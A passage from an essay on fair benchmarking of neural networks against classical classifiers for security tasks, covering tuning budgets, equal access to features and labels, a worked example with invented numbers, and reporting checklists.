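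Whether the network should get those extra trials depends on the claim. If the claim is about performance after 100 trials, the network's need for a longer search is a disadvantage that the result should reflect. If the claim is about the best each method can achieve, both searches should continue until their curves are nearly flat. The network may then get 600 trials and the SVM 100, which is fair as long as the SVM had stopped improving.

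Grid sizes can also be unequal for no good reason. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), which isn't about security, lists 864 configurations for a decision tree and 12 for a neural network, both scored by ten-fold cross-validation. That is 8,640 training runs for the tree and 120 for the network, so the network is the baseline that got too little tuning.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be useful. Card and colleagues point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner wouldn't change the conclusion. If the method with the large budget wins, its lead could come from the method, the budget or both. Their example is a published LSTM tuned with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian search. A team that can't match that much tuning can draw a conclusion only if its own model wins. This rule holds on average but not in every case,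 since a longer search sometimes ends with a worse model.

### Equal access to features and labels

As with search budgets, there is more than one way to treat both methods equally when choosing features. Giving both an identical table of features is simple, but it favours classical classifiers if experts designed the table for them. Giving both the raw bytes favours networks, which can learn their own features. The option that best fits most security claims is to give both methods the same information and let each use it in its own way, with a limit on the time spent designing features. For example, if a network reads ten consecutive flows, the SVM should be allowed features computed from the same ten.

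When equal access isn't possible, a comparison should report the results separately. *AFABench* (2025) evaluates methods that choose which features to acquire, such as which medical test to order next. It reports hard-budget and soft-budget methods separately because mixing them had often confounded earlier comparisons.

Labelled examples are also a budget. In their October 2026 study of intrusion detection, Jev-IDS, Severo and colleagues gave the same few labelled flows to the decision model Jev, the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash and a random forest. They also trained a second forest on the complete labelled pool. They say in their methods section that they treat any comparison between a detector with few labels and this second forest separately and identify it as "cross-budget".

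| Detector | Labelled flows | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 | 0.856 | 0.950 |
| Random forest | 5 | 0.748 | 0.740 |
| Random forest | complete pool | 0.765 | 0.964 |

The label marks the last row as a different comparison, but it doesn't make that comparison fair in other respects. The fully trained forest had a higher AUC than Jev, so it was slightly better at ranking attacks above normal traffic. It scored lower on F1 at least partly because all detectors used a threshold of 0.5. The forest also had a fixed 100 trees and no reported hyperparameter search. Jev's higher F1 looks like a small-budget win, but it is less convincing than such a win would normally be. Severo and colleagues acknowledge the threshold problem and leave detector-specific thresholds to future work.

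The paper also shows why a team should write down its claim first. Its abstract and conclusion describe a pilot on 300 flows in which Jev did better than another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But in the main results on 2,000 flows, Gemini had a higher F1 than Jev for every number of labelled examples.

Outside researchers can't apply the whole protocol to hosted models such as Jev, because they can't retrain them with new seeds and usually can't count the computing or data that went into them. Bouthillier and colleagues note that for models bought through an API, the test data is the only remaining source of variation. Any claim from the comparison therefore has to be about one finished model.

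### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has 20,000 programs, half of them malicious, and wants to compare a multilayer perceptron with an RBF SVM on the same table of features. It measures recall at a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on validation data. The smallest difference in recall that matters to the team is one percentage point.

The team uses nested cross-validation with five outer folds and three inner folds, and keeps each malware family in one fold. It runs 100 trials per method in each outer fold and retrains the winner with ten seeds. For each method this takes

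5 × (100 × 3 + 10) = 1,550 training runs.

The network needs about 258 hours at 10 minutes per run, or nearly 11 days on one GPU. The SVM needs 8.6 hours at 20 seconds per run. Since the SVM gives the same result with every seed, the team can skip its repeats and stop at 1,505 runs. The network's search takes 250 of its 258 hours, so halving the number of trials would save 125 hours, while halving the number of seeds would save only about four. Random search can run in parallel, so eight GPUs would finish the network's runs in about 32 hours.

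The team also uses the inner folds to choose the stopping point and the threshold. It stops training at the median of the network's best epochs across the three folds, and sets the threshold using scores for held-out programs. It can then retrain on all the outer training data without looking at the test fold.

Before adopting the protocol, the team had found a lead of three points for the network. Correcting one choice at a time reduces it:

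| Comparison, averaged over the five folds | SVM | Network | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default SVM; network configuration, epoch and seed chosen by test score | 88.0% | 91.0% | 3.0 |
| SVM tuned with 100 trials | 89.8% | 91.0% | 1.2 |
| Network configuration and epoch chosen on validation data | 89.8% | 90.6% | 0.8 |
| Mean of ten seeds instead of the best | 89.8% | 90.3% | 0.5 |

In the final comparison, the network's lead in the five folds is 1.4, −0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 points. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.67. With Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping training sets, the standard error is

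√[(1/5 + 1/4) × 0.67²] ≈ 0.45.

For five folds, t is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points.

This interval rules out the original three-point lead. It includes zero, so the team can't claim that the network is better. The team also can't claim that the methods are equivalent, because the 90% interval, from about −0.5 to 1.5, extends beyond the one-point margin. The team can report that after 100 trials per method, the comparison did not settle which one detects unseen families better, and that any lead for the network is probably below two points.

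The network's 50 final runs share five test folds and five searches, so they aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 0.3 to 0.7 and an apparent win. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, reshuffling the same programs many more times would shrink the interval only to about −0.15 to 1.15, which still includes zero. The team therefore needs new programs, preferably from new families. It would also need a time-ordered split to make any claim about future malware.

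### A version for small laboratories

A laboratory with one GPU can do a much smaller comparison:

1. Set aside one grouped or time-ordered test set.
2. Run 30 random trials of each method on one validation split.
3. Retrain each winner ten times, with a new seed and a new random sample of the training data each time.
4. Score all ten models of each method on the test set, and calculate the interval by resampling both the runs and the malware families.

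This requires 40 training runs per method, which take 6.7 hours for the network in the example and 13 minutes for the SVM. If scores are roughly normal, 30 trials give about 80% of the improvement expected from 100 trials.

Repeating a search of T trials on k splits takes about k × T training runs, while searching once and then doing k final runs takes only T + k. In the single-search design that Bouthillier and colleagues tested, each final run has a new test set, which contains examples the search has already used. Keeping one untouched test set avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which families happen to be in it.

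The small version can show only that the network chosen by one search beats the SVM chosen by one search on a particular test set. Another search might rank them differently, and the result might not hold for another set of families. A half-point lead would mean little in this design, but a ten-point lead with a narrow interval would still be worth reporting.

On small datasets, computing time is rarely a good reason to leave the classical classifiers untuned. A 100-trial search over semi-supervised methods and tree classifiers took Shu and colleagues 13 to 28 minutes with four parallel workers, on datasets of fewer than 15,000 examples. A team can also run the simple rule and the linear model first. If one of them is already nearly perfect, the team can't learn much about the network from that dataset and can save the GPU time.

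### What to report

The table shows what the team in the invented example would publish. The row on earlier work lists the manual tuning done before the official search.

| Item | SVM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | shared feature table | shared feature table |
| Search space | C from 0.01 to 1,000; γ from 0.00001 to 1; scaling on or off | 1 to 4 layers; width 64 to 1,024; learning rate 0.00001 to 0.01; dropout 0 to 0.5; scaling on or off |
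| Search | random, 100 trials per outer fold | random, 100 trials per outer fold |
| Computing time for the search | 8.3 processor-hours | 250 GPU-hours |
| Earlier work on this dataset | one default run | about 40 manual runs over two weeks |
| Stopping | solver converged in every run | median best epoch from inner folds |
| Threshold | 1% false positives on validation data | 1% false positives on validation data |
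| Final runs | 5 | 50 |
| Test recall | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Test false-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Network's lead, 95% interval | | 0.5 points (−0.7 to 1.7) |

The team should also publish the code, the exact splits, the chosen configurations and the score of every trial. It can keep a dated log of all experiments to record the earlier work as well. Card and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal by Sculley and colleagues for such a log.

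Existing checklists cover much of this table but don't require equal tuning. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. They include the population a claim covers, how the researchers tuned and selected the reported models, whether the baselines are appropriate, how the study prevents leakage, and how uncertain the results are. A paper could describe 100 tuning trials for its network and one default run for its SVM and still provide the tuning details the checklist calls for. A strict reviewer might object under the item on baselines, but no item sets a rule for tuning budgets.

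This gap may be deliberate, because Kapoor and colleagues avoid taking sides in ongoing debates about methods. They also wrote the checklist mainly for studies that use machine learning to answer a scientific question, such as how predictable people's lives are. A paper that proposes a new detector is closer to research on machine-learning methods, for which they say only that parts of the checklist could be useful. *REFORMS* covers data quality more fully than the table above, including where labels come from and whether the data represent the population the claim is about.

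The checklist by Card and colleagues is closer to this protocol. It includes the search ranges, number of trials, search method, best configurations, average running time of each approach, and expected validation performance. None of the 50 language-processing papers they examined reported every item, and only 14% gave running times. A completed checklist lets readers see whether the methods were tuned equally, but it doesn't require equal tuning.

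Conference rules are more general. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are "careful and honest" about strengths and weaknesses. Authors also fill in a checklist, where they may answer "no" if they justify it, for example because error bars would take too much computing. A single-run comparison with an untuned SVM could therefore meet the formal requirements, leaving reviewers to notice the problem.

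Checklists can change what researchers do. Pineau and colleagues, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the necessary code and data. After a checklist was introduced in 2019, over 75% of submissions included such material, although this was optional. Other changes in the field may have contributed to the increase. Authors could answer a similar item on the number of trials run for each method, including baselines, in one line per method.
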